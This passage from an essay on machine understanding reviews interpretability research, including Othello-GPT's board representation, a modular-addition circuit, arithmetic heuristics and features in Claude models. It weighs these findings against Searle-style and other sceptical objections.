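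They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's vectors. The best ones were wrong about 1.7% of squares. Similar probes were wrong about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the accuracy did not come from the probes alone. Li and colleagues then changed the vectors so that the probe indicated a different disc on one square. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position about which moves were now legal, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had no effect. The error rate was just as low for boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in training.

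These probes were not linear, so the network might have represented the board only in a tangled form that the probes had to sort out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes were only about 75% accurate at classifying squares as black, white or empty, but 99.6% accurate at classifying them as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. The network did not need to represent fixed colours, because the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's owner by adding a single vector.

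In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

Researchers often call such a structure a world model, meaning a representation that preserves the relations between things in some domain and that the system uses. A system can predict well without an accurate world model. Chen and colleagues mention one trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although its predictions implied a map with impossible streets. Some theorists also require that a system be able to plan with its world model. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out future moves, but its training rewarded legal moves, not winning, and so did not require it to do so.

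### Many small rules

A person can state the rule for trapping discs in one sentence and apply it anywhere on the board. Othello-GPT instead seems to work out who holds each square with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that sometimes conflict. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one such rule that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 while certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has progressed and favour edge squares late in the game, when moves there are more often legal.

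Nanda and colleagues had already found that, in the second half of the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly. It had probably learned shortcuts for a nearly full board, where most empty squares are legal moves. But it still used its representation of the board, since changing a disc in that representation changed its moves.

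These findings are compatible. Othello-GPT has an accurate record of the board and uses it, but updates it with a patchwork of rules. The network does well if understanding Othello means knowing the position, but the evidence is much weaker if it means grasping the rule that explains why discs change colour. A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that a patchwork may be close to the best this kind of network can do, which is plausible because the network has only eight layers and can't repeat a step as many times as needed.

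### Adding on a circle

Another small network did learn a single general method. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2023 experiment on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. The experimenters trained a one-layer transformer on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest.

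The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it suddenly became almost perfect on the new sums. This happened only when training penalised large weights, which discourages storing many separate answers.

The method it had learned treats numbers as positions on a circle:

1. Turn each number into an angle. On the simplest circle, a becomes x = 2πa/113 and b becomes y = 2πb/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of each.
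2. Combine the angles, using the school formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the 113 drops out by itself.
3. Give every possible answer c a score that is highest when turning back by c leads to the starting point.

On one circle this is too imprecise. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998. So the network uses five circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds k, and adds up the scores:

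score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

At higher speeds, 12 and 14 score lower, but distant wrong answers can score high. At double speed, 69 scores 0.998, though it scores about −1 on the simplest circle. Only 13 gets the top score on every circle.

The researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training and found that the general method had developed gradually before the sudden improvement, which came as the network lost its memorised answers. For a while, the network had a general method that its test scores didn't reflect, which is a clear case of competence without performance.

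The network resembles the reader of Levesque's pamphlet, who has learned to add without knowing what numbers are. It is also a good example of compression in Wilkenfeld's sense, since a short method replaces a table of 12,769 (113 × 113) sums. But its weights are specific to the modulus 113, so it can't compute 55 + 71 with a modulus of 100, which someone who understood modular addition could do.

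### Arithmetic in larger models

Language models seem to add less tidily. Beckmann and Queloz cite Nikankin and colleagues and several other groups, who found that models combine many partial rules. To add 36 and 59, one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models used one mechanism to estimate that the sum was around 92, another to work out that it ended in 5, and a third to work out that its last two digits were 95. None of these mechanisms has to be able to add on its own. If the estimate is within five of the true sum, the first two are enough, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

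The same partial rules serve many different sums, so this method is more than a lookup table, but it falls short of Levesque's pamphlet because a rough estimate of a twenty-digit sum would leave far too many candidate answers. A model can still add long numbers by writing out the columns in its reasoning trace, since it then needs the partial rules only for small sums.

### Three levels of understanding

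Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to define three levels of understanding. They treat understanding as a matter of seeing connections, and at each level a different mechanism makes the connections.

| Level | What the model connects | Mechanism | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions and pictures of the same thing | A feature, which is a direction in the model's vectors | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
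| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them | Weights that link features, or a record that the model updates as it reads | Recall of facts, and Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that carries out the rule | The modular addition network |

Finding a feature is difficult because a model packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In 2024, researchers used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. A 2025 study found a feature for eyes that also responds to the colon in ":)" and to code that draws eyes. This is hard to explain if the model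 only tracks which words occur together.

The evidence that models use these features properly is weaker than the evidence that they have them. When the researchers forced the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude wrote, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature clearly affects what Claude writes, but making Claude say something absurd is a poor test of whether it normally uses the feature to write accurately about the bridge.

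At the second level, a weight that links "Golden Gate Bridge" to "San Francisco" lets a model recall where the bridge is. Calling this understanding is generous, since a reference book also stores facts. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is a better example because it changes with every move, and many squares together determine which moves are legal.

Beckmann and Queloz say that the modular addition network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. That claim seems too strong for a network that can't change its modulus or explain anything. But the network does have a procedure that covers cases that weren't in its training data, which is the most important thing a memorised table lacks.

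They also argue that models keep shallow methods when they acquire deeper ones. A language model is a "motley mix" of memorised passages, shortcuts and general circuits, all working at the same time. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway in Claude 3.5 promotes sports in general because the question contains the word "sport", while another promotes basketball because of the name. The syllogism circuit is another example, since stored knowledge can override it.

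In a 2025 experiment, Merullo and colleagues partly separated a language model's reasoning from its memorised knowledge by removing the parts of the model that matter only for a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in front of it. A language model's logical competence therefore depends less than one might expect on the particular facts it has memorised. However, the experiment didn't remove everything the model had learned about the world, so the edited model was still far from a pure theorem prover.

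Newer models have replaced the Claude models in these studies. They may contain a different mix, with more general circuits or fewer.

### Only more syntax

A follower of Searle can accept all of these results. The man who calculates a language model's output by hand could also carry out the interventions, by crossing out some numbers and writing in others. He would see the answers change without knowing what they were about, so on this view the researchers have only found more syntax.

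The interventions show that Othello-GPT plays legally because its states correspond to squares on a board. This strengthens Wright's case that a model's vectors are systematically related to what they stand for, but further probes will not settle whether this correspondence amounts to meaning. On a model-based account, however, the experiments bear directly on whether the machine understands.

### Who supplies the labels

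People decided to look for "mine" and "yours". Harding points out that a vector carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, and researchers choose the decoder. So one might suspect the meaning is in the labels, as it was in Wright's graph of deadly animals.

Labels can't explain why the interventions work, because the network's moves change as the rules of Othello require whatever anyone calls the direction that the researchers altered. But the labels go beyond what the experiments establish. If we swap the rows and columns of an Othello board, every legal game is still legal, so the network's states fit the real board and its mirror image equally well. They would also fit a table of numbers in a computer's memory. As in the permutation argument, this fit isn't enough to make the states about wooden boards and discs. Whatever does so must come from something else, perhaps the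 history of the games the network learned from.

### Patchworks in people

If using a bag of heuristics rules out understanding, it may rule it out in people too, since they rely heavily on shortcuts. Someone adding 36 and 59, for instance, may also estimate the total and work out the last digit separately. We know much less about the mechanisms in people's heads than about those in small networks, so it's easy to compare a model's actual workings with a flattering account of our own.

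Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts, but they think people can also notice when a shortcut fails, override it, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They think models lack this drive towards simplicity, so even broad success doesn't show whether a model relies on a principle or on many separate tricks. This is a better reason for caution than the patchwork itself. Yet people's ability to override their shortcuts may also consist of simpler mechanisms, as Dennett would expect, and a model that checks its own work in a reasoning trace does something similar. The important difference seems to be how reliably a system corrects its shortcuts, which is a matter of degree.

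### What would move a sceptic

Evidence from inside a model can persuade only sceptics whose doubts are empirical, such as those who think that current models just track which words occur together.

Suppose a model reads a story in which Maria leaves her keys in a drawer. Researchers find the internal state that records where the keys are and change it from "drawer" to "car", without changing the text. If the model works by word association, "car" and words that often occur near it should become more likely in general. If the model represents the situation, its answers should change only where the location of the keys matters. It should now say that Maria has to go outside to get them and that someone who breaks into the car could take them, but its answers about her job and her sister should stay the same.

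The sceptic would be right to ask that the researchers say in advance which answers will change. The same alteration should work when the questions are in French or the story is told in pictures, but fail in an untrained network. The state should also account for most of the model's answers about the keys, because even a good representation explains little of what the model does if the model usually relies on shortcuts instead. Othello-GPT meets several of these conditions for a board with 64 squares. The experiment with Maria's keys would have to meet them in a model trained on ordinary text, about a situation that nobody had designed to be easy to decode.
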